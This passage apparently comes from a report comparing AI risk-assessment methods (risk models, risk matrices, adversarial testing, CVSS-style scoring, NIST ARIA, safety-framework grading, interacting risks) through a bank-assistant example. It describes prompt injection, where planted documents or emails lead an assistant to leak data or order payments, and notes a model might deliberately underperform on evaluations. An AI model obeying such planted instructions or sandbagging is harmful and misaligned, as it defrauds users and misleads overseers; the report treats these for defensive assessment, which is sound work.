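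The modellers start by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyber attacks, existing lists of the three yield 560 combinations, so the modellers keep only those that are plausible, that have happened before, or where AI seems likely to make a difference.

They then break each scenario into factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

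The bank's 42 attempts might come from 14 criminals who each try three times. Separating the two numbers is useful because AI can attract new attackers and can also let each attacker try more often. The chance of success usually needs to be split too, into the stages of an attack. Smaller stages are easier to judge and to match with a test. But every split leaves out routes that an expert would have included in an overall estimate without saying so, and experts who picture different mechanisms may give answers that don't fit together.

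The third step is to estimate a baseline, the harm to expect without AI. The bank needs one too, because human clerks also fall for fraudulent emails. If clerks alone would have a 4% chance of causing such a loss each year, the assistant adds six percentage points, not ten. The modellers take their baselines from historical frequencies and incident reports, and ask a specialist to review them. To test whether such a review catches errors, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with relatively good records.

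Next, the modellers pick indicators, which are measurements of an AI model that give evidence about the factors. Adversarial tests and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, would be the most informative. But they are expensive, and each result applies to one AI model that will soon be out of date, so Murray, Barrett and colleagues mainly use benchmarks. Each benchmark must be relevant to its factor, and the best AI models must still score well below the maximum. A bank that wants to assess only its own assistant can use its own test instead.

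No data connect a benchmark score to the number of successful crimes, so the fifth step relies on expert judgement. The modellers ask, for instance, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware with an AI model that can solve a given benchmark task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, every expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again. One risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

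The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The modellers turn each expert's ranges into probability distributions. A computer draws one value for every factor, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times. In the bank's case, one draw might be 60 attempts, a success rate of 0.6% and a 30% chance of passing the checks, which gives a yearly probability of 10%. Another might be 90 attempts, 2% and 40%, which gives 51%. Every draw takes all its values from the same expert, so that it reflects one person's view of the scenario.

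The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the *average* yearly harm, not how much the harm varies by chance from year to year. The bank's average yearly loss may lie anywhere between €4,000 and €53,000, but in any given year it loses either nothing or €200,000. Murray, Barrett and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because their method probably understates the total when a few rare disasters account for much of the harm.

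### Nine risk models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They graded attackers from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states), measured harm in US dollars, and assumed that attackers get around all of an AI model's safeguards. In the table, "AI of 2025" means the best benchmark results available in October 2025.

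| Attacker | Scenario | Estimated yearly harm with AI of 2025, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher, with the largest increase |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords for sale to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Overloading a company's servers | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
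| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

The indicators were two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench uses hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. The best AI models of the time solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% in BountyBench. The researchers also estimated the harm from an AI model that could reliably solve every task, and that estimate was significantly higher still. Much stronger AI models have come out since, so the 2025 column is out of date.

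Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. In some scenarios AI increased risk mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by raising the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. These differences affect which defence is worth paying for, and a single capability threshold for "cyber" would miss them.

These results depend heavily on who supplied the estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Even for that one scenario, each expert had to provide up to 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

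In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its factors. If three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger than the simulated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten.

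The human estimates are not a reliable standard for comparison either. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should normally give a wide range. The researchers measured how well each expert's ranges followed this rule, and the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks.

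The two decreases in the table need particular caution. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of 2025 would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But the researchers also found a statistical cause. For quantities, they calculated the mean of an estimate as

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline for a type of attack is most likely 10 a year but could be anything from 5 to 105, with a mean of 25. A simulated expert then judges that AI raises the most likely number to 11, with a narrower range of 6 to 22. The mean falls to 12, so the risk model estimates that AI cuts the number of attacks by about half, even though the expert raised the most likely number. The researchers found traces of this effect in other scenarios, where increases in other factors outweighed it.

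Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider them more useful for comparisons. That is fair within one scenario, but comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because the effect is strongest where the baseline happens to be most lopsided. The risk models also don't yet account for companies improving their security in response to AI, which would reduce the harm.

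### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Nine detailed scenarios leave out a great deal. Wisakanto and colleagues instead trade depth for breadth. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants, and defend the choice by saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors work through a long list of aspects of an AI system in four categories: its capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, they ask what harm would become possible if that aspect were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same. They look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted, and from incompetence, where it fails at its job. They can also examine aspects in pairs.

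The assessors then trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. In one of the framework's examples, which resembles the bank's case, a system can add outside documents to its knowledge base. Somebody plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system stores it. During a routine query, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to an outsider.

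For each pathway, the assessors choose one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity bands. The highest likelihood band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers odds below one in a trillion. The severity bands run from marginal harm to global catastrophe. Assessors can estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that the capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report gives the highest level for each group of aspects and for the whole system.

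For a risk without precedent, a wide band is better than a figure like "3.7%", which implies too much precision. The boundary problem remains, because the bank's estimate of 10% lies almost exactly on the lower edge of the top band and its range of 2% to 26% extends into the band below. The final table is also a risk matrix, with the poor resolution that Cox described, although looking up a level avoids multiplying class numbers. The scale would hardly suit the bank, because all four of the bank's risks are tiny compared with a global catastrophe.

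When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the framework takes the cautious option and uses the highest well-argued estimate, whereas the SaferAI method gives every expert equal weight. A regulator who fears missing a disaster may prefer to use the highest estimate, but someone dividing a budget among many risks may not, because it can favour whichever team has the most pessimistic member. There is little evidence yet on how consistently assessors use the framework, since Wisakanto and colleagues published its workbook as an early version still in initial user testing.

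### How far such estimates can be trusted

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts wanted more risk modelling but had serious doubts about its present state. They found the data limited. Incident databases may record an attack but not the tools used, and registers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, nobody will be able to observe the baseline of what they would have achieved without it. Experts simulated by AI could fill some of the gaps, but the estimates of AI risk would then come from the same kind of system being assessed.

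Modellers also have almost no outcomes to check their predictions against. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of flood records, but the AI catastrophes that these risk models describe have not happened. Modellers can still make partial checks, such as varying an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes, or comparing a single step of the model with a controlled uplift study. They can also test some predictions. One of the SaferAI ransomware models implies that attacks per criminal group would rise substantially once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, enough for security companies to notice. Even then, it would be hard to attribute the rise to a particular level of AI capability, because AI models and crime keep changing at the same time.

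The bank is better placed to test its risk model. The model predicts 42 serious attempts a year, or three to four a month, and a payment order in response to about one attempt in 100. It also predicts only about one actual loss in ten years, so losses are too rare to test it with. But if the bank counts 15 serious attempts in the first month, it knows that one of the model's inputs is badly wrong.

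Some participants doubted that more detailed risk models would give better estimates. A more detailed model needs more numbers, and if most of them are guesses, the result can look precise while depending on assumptions that nobody can support. If ten factors are multiplied together and each is 50% too high, the result is about 58 times the correct value. The participants thought order-of-magnitude estimates from several weak sources might be the best available for now.

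Incomplete coverage is arguably the most serious problem for regulators. Any set of scenarios includes only part of what could happen, so the total tends to be a lower bound, which can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough. The bank's 10%, for example, covers only outsiders who hide instructions in emails. If the bank's €25,000 limit applied to all mistaken payments, an expected loss of €20,000 from this one cause would not prove that the bank had stayed within the limit.

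The workshop's main response was to build several risk models instead of looking for the best one, partly because different questions need different designs. Deciding whether a risk has crossed a limit may require cautious, upper-end assumptions, while choosing between safeguards requires an accurate picture of how each one interrupts the attack. Comparing models also shows which assumptions matter, which is why climate scientists and epidemiologists routinely combine them. Two risk models may disagree widely about yearly damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order, and that ranking is enough for many decisions.

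The bank could build a second estimate from the losses of similar banks. Suppose 3 in 100 of them lost money to hidden instructions last year. A probability of 3% gives an expected loss of €6,000, compared with €20,000 from the first model. Both estimates are below the limit, which makes the bank's decision somewhat safer. The assessors could also investigate why the estimates differ, such as whether the other banks have stricter checks or receive fewer attempts.

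Such agreement means much less if the models share their inputs. Two risk models that rely on the same 300 emails will both be wrong if the testers were unskilled. Murray, Barrett and colleagues similarly warn that if evaluations fail to draw out what an AI model can do, or the AI model deliberately underperforms, every risk model that uses those evaluations will underestimate the harm.

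## How the methods compare on the same questions

The bank's assessors have four results for the payment triggered by a hidden instruction. The colour rating is amber and the matrix score is 9. In the adversarial test, 3 of 300 emails succeeded. The risk model gives a 10% yearly probability of a loss and an expected loss of €20,000. These results do not contradict each other, because the four methods measure different things.

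| | Colour rating | Risk score | Adversarial test | Risk model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answered | Which agreed action applies? | Which risk deserves attention first? | Can an attacker make this system fail, and how often do these attacks work? | How much harm is likely, and by which steps? |
| Evidence needed | A criterion, cut-offs and enough information to pick a class | A likelihood class and a severity class | A copy of the system, a threat model and a rule for success | Test results, records of incidents and expert estimates |
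| Ranking the results | Between classes only | Unreliable | Sound only if attacks, effort and rule for success match | Sound if the gap exceeds the uncertainty |
| Adding the results | No | No | No, because successes differ in severity | Expected losses in the same unit, but not probabilities |
| Repeatability | Good if a measured figure decides the class, poor otherwise | Varies widely with the instructions | Fair with the same attacks, poor with a new team | Exact for the calculation, poor for expert estimates |
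| Cost | Minutes | Minutes | Hours to months | Weeks to months |
| Typical error | Hiding large differences within a class | Putting risks in the wrong order | Taking "nothing found" for safety | Leaving out a route to harm |
| Ease of gaming | Easy: move a cut-off | Easy: pick classes that give the desired score | Moderate: use weak testers or a narrow rule for success | Moderate: adjust a factor that nobody can check |

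The differences in how the methods rank and add risks matter most when money is short. Suppose the bank can afford only one safeguard this year, either a clerk who approves payments or tighter limits on the assistant's access to customer records. The adversarial test doesn't help with this choice, because nobody has tested the leak and the clerk acts only after the assistant submits a payment order, so the attack success rate stays at 1%. In the matrix, the clerk lowers the payment's score from 9 to 6, and the access limits lower the leak's score to 8. Each safeguard improves one risk's colour by one step.

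The bank can compare the safeguards only by their expected losses. The clerk saves about €16,000 a year and the access limits save €15,000. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so the bank should choose the cheaper safeguard.

Gaming a score matters most when the assessor also wants the launch to go ahead. It is especially easy if the assessor sees the score while choosing the inputs. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, quote a participant who arbitrarily assumed that an attacker needed physical access to a computer, so that a flaw would be rated "low". The participant probably had an honest motive, since a low score seemed right for that flaw. But an assessor who chooses inputs to get a desired score can't then use the score as evidence that the rating is right.

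### How far assessors agree

The participant was using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for rating security flaws in software. The assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a login, and a formula converts the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each.

The participants disagreed on basic questions. One flaw let an attacker leave a malicious script on a web page, which would run in the browser of anyone who opened the page. The official guidance counts opening the page as a user action, and 58% of participants did too. For a flaw of this kind that requires no login and does limited harm, answering that no user action is needed raises the score from 6.1 to 7.2 and the level from "medium" to "high".

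Another question is whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. Participants split about 60 to 40 on each of the five flaws the researchers examined for this question. At a 60-40 split, two participants picked at random would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they had answered by coin toss.

People also rated the same flaw differently at different times. When 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Years of experience did not affect how well people scored. About 30% of participants had never read the official documents, and people who normally consulted them while scoring did better.

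Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that experts had found contentious, so these figures probably overstate the disagreement in everyday work. But an earlier survey they summarise used mostly randomly chosen flaws, yet 38% of its ratings differed in level from those in the main US database.

Raters can agree much more closely. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) had eight people from universities and companies score threats to AI agents that make payments, a case close to the bank's. They used the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which combines CVSS questions with ten factors specific to AI agents. Each person scored 15 of the 25 threats in the sample. Two people who scored the same threat reached the same severity band 92.3% of the time. Of the 120 scores, 111 also fell in the band that an earlier rater had assigned.

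Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If three quarters of the threats belonged in one band and the rest in the next, two raters who assigned bands at random in those proportions would agree 62.5% of the time and disagree 37.5%. The actual disagreement of 7.7% would then be about four fifths lower than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which makes this kind of correction, was 0.80 in the study. Its 95% interval was wide, from 0.52 to 0.98, because the sample had only 25 threats.

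The study's design probably explains much of the improvement. The raters practised on two examples, and the questionnaire specified how the agents were connected. Aviv and colleagues calculated the scores themselves, so the raters could not adjust an answer until the result looked right. But the agreement figures cover only the final bands, and two raters can differ on several answers and still reach the same band.

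The bank can copy most of this with little effort. Two assessors can answer the questions separately, a colleague can calculate the scores, and the assessors can then discuss any answers that differ. This would make the rating more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If the description they work from doesn't mention that the assistant opens attachments, both will miss the same attack.

### Three kinds of test on the same application

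Different kinds of test can also give different results for the same system. The US standards agency NIST studies this in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). ARIA puts each application through model testing with a fixed set of prompts, then red teaming, and then field testing, in which people use the application for ordinary tasks. The NIST official Mark Przybocki says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe a complex system.

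Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. Discussing a television series without spoilers stood in for protecting confidential information. A meal planner represented the risks of personalisation, and a travel planner represented the risk of stating falsehoods confidently.

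Annotators judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST combines the answers in a "measurement tree". Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The tree first combines the answers to each question, then the questions within each group of people, and then the groups within each kind of test, mostly by averaging. The number at the top is the highest of the three test results. A reader can trace that number down to single questions.

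NIST (2025) published example trees for three applications:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Top of the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application got its highest score from a different kind of test. If NIST had only used red teaming, the meal planner would have scored 3.39 instead of 6.30, and NIST would have missed its worst result, which came from simple prompts such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease.

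It also came from a very small sample, since NIST lists only eight scripted prompts for meal planning. Taking the highest of the three results is cautious, but it lets a few bad answers determine the score. Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between the scripted prompts and the field test. Users may have missed mistakes that the annotators noticed, or the prompts may not resemble what people really ask a meal planner. The bank would want to know which is true, because a customer may well be satisfied with wrong advice.

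NIST warns against comparing the three applications with each other because each had a different task. The trees also contain no measure of uncertainty, and Greenberg and colleagues consider them better suited to describing a system than to ranking it against others. Averaging the questionnaire answers is also a problem because the answers are on ordinal scales.

The numbers are called risk scores, but they cover only whether an application works as intended. A meal planner's score of 6.30 can't be converted into a probability of illness or a number of people who might fall ill. In this report's terms, the trees measure hazards. According to NIST's publication list, a planning manual for organisations that want to run such evaluations followed in September 2026.

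### Grading the developers' own frameworks

Outside graders have also assessed how AI developers manage risk. Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, sorted into four equally weighted areas. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). The researchers also calculated what a developer would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

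| Area | Highest score | Median | Best practices combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The lowest overall score was 8%, for Cohere. Low scores are not surprising, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The last column is more informative, because it shows that a typical developer could triple its score by adopting commitments its competitors have already made.

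The link between testing and risk analysis is the weakest in this comparison. No developer commits to using red-teaming findings in its risk models, and all twelve score 10% or less on this criterion. Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios, but no developer publishes a probability or severity for its scenarios. A test result can therefore show that a model has reached a capability threshold, but there is no published estimate of harm to update with that result. The bank would be in the same position if it found three emails that got past its filter but had no yearly probability to revise.

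As with most scores, the average grades depend on the numbers assigned to labels. A framework gets 25% for addressing a criterion "partially" and 50% for addressing it "moderately". Meta's lead over Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, is too small to be meaningful. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because its grading covered more than the written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

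More fundamentally, they graded developers' written promises. A developer with careful but unpublished procedures gets a low score, while one that ignores its own commitments can get a high one. The study cites the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing the model and its tests), although its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

Later gradings cover more of what the companies do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has a panel of experts grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. The December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index covered eight companies (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), and the July 2026 edition covered nine. On a scale where an A is worth 4, the leading scores were 2.66 for Anthropic (C+), 2.28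 for OpenAI (C) and 2.01 for Google DeepMind (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave none of the nine companies a grade above C+ for risk assessment, and four failed. Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

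Both gradings put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the rest. They differ more on xAI, which was close to the median in SaferAI's study but got an F in July 2026. The company may have got worse in between, or the broader criteria may have counted against it. Neither grading measures how dangerous a company's models are, so a C+ does not mean that a bank using one of them faces a low probability of fraud.

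### Whether testing could replace rating

Assessors disagree so much that one could argue for dropping ratings and relying on adversarial tests, on the grounds that observations from tests are better evidence than the opinions behind ratings.

Ratings can rest on opinion or measurement, depending on the evidence available. Many rest on opinion, including the bank's original 10% for the fraudulent payment. But MLCommons grades chatbots by their measured rates of unsafe answers, and a bank with ten years of fraud records can choose a likelihood class by counting past cases.

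Tests rely only partly on observation. The log entry that shows a payment order is an observation, but people chose the attacks and decided what would count as a success. People or AI models often have to interpret the outcome as well. In the ARIA pilot, annotators had to judge whether an application had broken its rules. Of the 741 judgements on this question, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 (15%) were "unable to determine". When annotators did decide, they found a violation 29% of the time, compared with 18% in a smaller set of 267 calibrated judgements. The two sets may contain different conversations, but a gap this size is a good reason to check how annotators reach their decisions.

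Observation is better evidence than opinion when both address the same question, such as whether the filter stops every hidden instruction. But a success rate provides no evidence about how many attackers there are or how large a loss would be.

Severity is the clearest example of something that success rates don't measure. Suppose the testers find two weaknesses that each work in 1% of attempts. One makes the assistant pay €200,000 to a stranger, and the other makes it answer a customer in rhyme. Another 10,000 attempts would not show which weakness the bank should fix first, so somebody has to judge how bad each outcome would be. The testers had already made a rough judgement of severity when they decided to look for fraudulent payments rather than rhymes.

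Adversarial testing also rarely reveals some weaknesses. Aviv and colleagues conclude that it is good for finding flaws in how an AI agent reasons, while reviews of code and configuration are better at finding flaws in cryptography, data retention or third-party components. If the bank keeps customers' emails for longer than it should, an inspector can see this in the settings, but an attacker's email may never reveal it.

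The argument is therefore a good reason for the bank to replace guesses with measurements wherever it can. The bank still needs a rating, because it has to combine the measurements with a judgement of severity and decide what to do.

### When a rating is enough, and what should come first

For some systems, a rating without any test may be enough. The best argument for this is that rating takes less work. The median CVSS assessment takes five minutes, whereas the ARIA pilot involved 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and seven annotators, and a detailed risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

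Suppose the bank also has an assistant that books meeting rooms. It makes two mistakes a week, each wasting €50 of somebody's time, or about €5,000 a year. A test that costs €20,000 would take almost four years to pay for itself, even if it led the bank to eliminate every mistake. The bank should rate this system green and spend the money elsewhere.

The argument works only if the stakes are low, and the type of use is a poor guide to the stakes. If the assistant can read every calendar in the bank, a leak could reveal who is meeting whom about a takeover. Assessors should therefore consider the worst the system could do with the access it has. Skipping testing is much safer when the worst possible loss is small than when a serious loss is only estimated to be unlikely.

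For higher-stakes systems, published guidance generally puts a rough assessment before detailed work. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a matrix for the initial sift. According to UMBC (2026), NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, on which NIST sought comments in August 2026, has organisations design tests around their system's real-world risks and objectives. To do this, they need some idea of those risks beforehand.

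But a test limited to known risks will rarely find new ones. The criteria that Stelling and colleagues use therefore place open-ended red teaming, where testers look for any kind of harm, in the identification stage. The findings should then inform the risk models that justify the thresholds and safeguards. Przybocki describes a similar loop, in which red teaming uncovers unexpected behaviour that later evaluations examine more closely.

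The bank can combine these recommendations. Its assessors first rate the four risks roughly and let the testers spend a few days attacking the assistant without a fixed target. They add any new risks to the list and run larger tests on those that could cause serious losses. The measured rates go into the risk model, and the assessors use its estimates to choose safeguards and assign the colours the board will see. If the testers discover in the first week that the assistant forwards attachments to strangers, the bank can stop this before paying anyone to model the other risks.

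## What it means for risks to interact

The bank has rated its four risks as if they never affected each other. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs €200,000 because the monitoring program stops the attacker after the first transfer, and a monitoring failure on its own costs €20,000 in staff time. If the monitoring is down when an attacker succeeds, three transfers go through before anyone notices, and the bank loses €620,000. The separate estimates add up to €220,000 because they leave out the two extra transfers, worth €400,000, that go through only when both failures happen together.

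### A definition

Two risks *interact* if the occurrence or treatment of one changes the likelihood or severity of the other. The definition includes treatment because a safeguard against one risk can affect another even if neither occurs.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives a related definition from epidemiology, in which two exposures, such as smoking and asbestos, interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether the analyst adds or multiplies the effects. Suppose 1% of attacks on the assistant succeed, a fault in the filter alone raises this to 2%, and a longer memory alone raises it to 3%. With both changes, adding the two increases gives 4%, while multiplying the two factors gives 6%. A measured rate of 6% therefore counts as an interaction only if the analyst adds.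 For losses, the bank should add, because it would have lost €220,000 if the two failures had not affected each other.

### Five forms of interaction

| Form | Example at the bank | What usually changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common cause | A faulty model update makes the assistant obey instructions in emails, and attackers obtain both a payment and customer data | Likelihood of both |
| Triggering | A criminal uses leaked account details to write an email that obtains a payment | Likelihood |
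| Worsening | With monitoring down, an attacker gets three transfers instead of one | Severity |
| Side effect of a safeguard | Tighter limits on access to customer records prevent leaks but lead to worse advice | Likelihood, severity or both |
| Accumulation | Many small errors keep the complaints team so busy that a report of fraud has to wait | Both |

Common causes are a particular concern in AI because many products share a foundation model, a large general model that companies adapt to their own uses. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a minor defect in such a model can spread to many of the settings where it is used, making safety failures correlated. If the bank's assistant and its monitoring program run on the same model, one cleverly written email may fool both.

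One failure triggers another if the second would not otherwise have happened, and worsens it if the second would have happened anyway but does more damage as a result. Disaster researchers draw the line slightly differently. The Disaster Risk Gateway's entry for *(Triggering) Relationship* covers one hazard causing another, while its entry for *(Amplification) Relationship* covers any increase in likelihood or magnitude. For the bank, it is more useful to separate likelihood from severity, because a better filter reduces likelihood and a cap on payments reduces severity. Triggering can also run in a loop. Kolt and colleagues give the example of power outages that cause internet outages, which then cause further power outages.

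Assessors easily overlook the side effects of safeguards because they record a safeguard as a reduction in risk. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) found the same gap in climate research. For example, growing crops for bioenergy can reduce emissions but also displace food crops.

*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys "unintended interactions" in machine learning, where a defence against one risk makes a model more or less vulnerable to others. One such defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deceptive inputs so that it learns to resist them. This can increase risks to privacy and fairness, according to *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for studying these interactions. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that defences change how much a model memorises its training data or fits it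 too closely, both of which many attacks exploit. They used this idea to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both.

*Amulet* treats conflicts between defences as a separate problem from their side effects. When two defences conflict, the bank is less protected than it thinks against risks it already knows about, whereas a side effect may increase a risk that nobody is watching.

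Safeguards can also have side effects on people. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how detailed explanations, which should help a doctor check an AI system's recommendation, can overload the doctor, who then accepts it without checking. Too many warnings can have a similar effect. The clerk who approves the bank's payments could be overloaded in the same way if the assistant attaches a page of reasons to each one. The paper draws on studies from several fields, but its overall account of how such risks trigger each other still needs testing.

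Risks accumulate when they draw on the same capacity to respond. Suppose the bank's complaints team can handle 50 cases a week, and that wrong advice produces 30, false alarms 15 and misdirected emails 10. The team could deal with any one of these alone, but together they make 55 cases, so the backlog grows by five a week. After ten weeks, a customer who reports a fraudulent payment waits a week for an answer, which gives the attacker a week to try again.

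*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the same idea to society. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody knows where the threshold for collapse lies, and Kasirzadeh does not try to estimate it.

### Correlation, aggregation and interacting agents

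Two things interact when one affects the other, which is different from being correlated, or tending to occur together. The letter *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases* makes this distinction for statistical models, where an interaction means that the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. For example, fraud attempts and complaints about advice may both rise every December without interacting, in which case stopping the fraud would not reduce the complaints.

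Risks can also interact without being correlated. A monitoring failure can triple the cost of a fraudulent payment without making such payments more likely. An assessor who searches the incident records for failures that tend to coincide would miss this interaction, which costs the bank €400,000 whenever both happen.

Risk managers use "aggregation" to mean combining judgements on single risks into one judgement on the whole system, which is necessary whether or not the risks interact. Climate researchers use the word differently. The caption of the IPCC's *Increasingly complex climate-related risks* distinguishes risks that compound, risks that cascade, and independent factors that only "aggregate" by occurring at the same time. Simpson and colleagues give the example of a wildfire and an earthquake. But if both disasters require the same fire engines, each makes the other more severe, so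 the two risks interact even though their causes are independent.

Interaction between risks is different from interaction between AI *agents*. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, study risks that emerge when several agents act on each other. In one of their scenarios, agents that trade electricity tacitly collude, which means they keep prices high without agreeing to. This is a single risk that arises from several agents. Risks can also interact where there is only one agent, as when a leak and a fraudulent payment interact at a bank that runs a single assistant.

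The two notions overlap in practice, because a failure in one agent can cause a failure in another. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes systems of several AI components in which risks spread from agent to agent and unexpected behaviour can arise even when each component complies with the rules. No EU instrument requires a list of the types of risk in such systems.

A "systemic" risk need not involve interaction between risks. Kolt and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk for largely ignoring how risks cascade. This is a little harsh, because the Act's full wording includes effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain". But a defect that spreads from one model to a thousand companies may still be a single large-scale risk that doesn't make any other risk more likely.

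Kolt and colleagues also quote a definition of a complex system from the social scientist Herbert Simon: one in which it is "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole", even for someone who knows the parts and how they interact. Risks can interact even in a simple system. For example, one line of arithmetic is enough to calculate the cost of a fraudulent payment during a monitoring failure. Assessors should therefore look for interacting risks even where nothing about the system seems complex.

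### Testing the definition on hard cases

Suppose the bank's monitoring program and its advice service fail only when their shared data centre loses power, so they always fail together. The bank can check whether one failure affects the other by asking what would happen if it prevented only one. A backup battery for either system would leave the other failing as often as before, so neither failure affects the other. There is still *dependence* between them, because learning that one has occurred changes the probability of the other.

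The two failures meet the definition of interaction only through treatment, since a more reliable power supply would make both less likely. Assessors who leave out common causes may plan for the failures to happen separately and then face both at once. That is a reason to count common causes as interactions, although it would also be reasonable to reserve the word for cases where one risk acts on another.

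One risk can also make another less likely. If the payment function breaks down, nobody can obtain a fraudulent payment until it works again. *Hazard interactions and interaction networks* (Gill and Malamud, 2016) includes "impedance" among the relationships between hazards. The definition covers such cases because it requires only a change, not an increase. If the payment function is down a tenth of the time and attackers don't try again later, making it fully reliable would raise the yearly probability of fraud from 10% to about 11%. The repair is probably still worth making, but the bank should consider the added risk of fraud when deciding.

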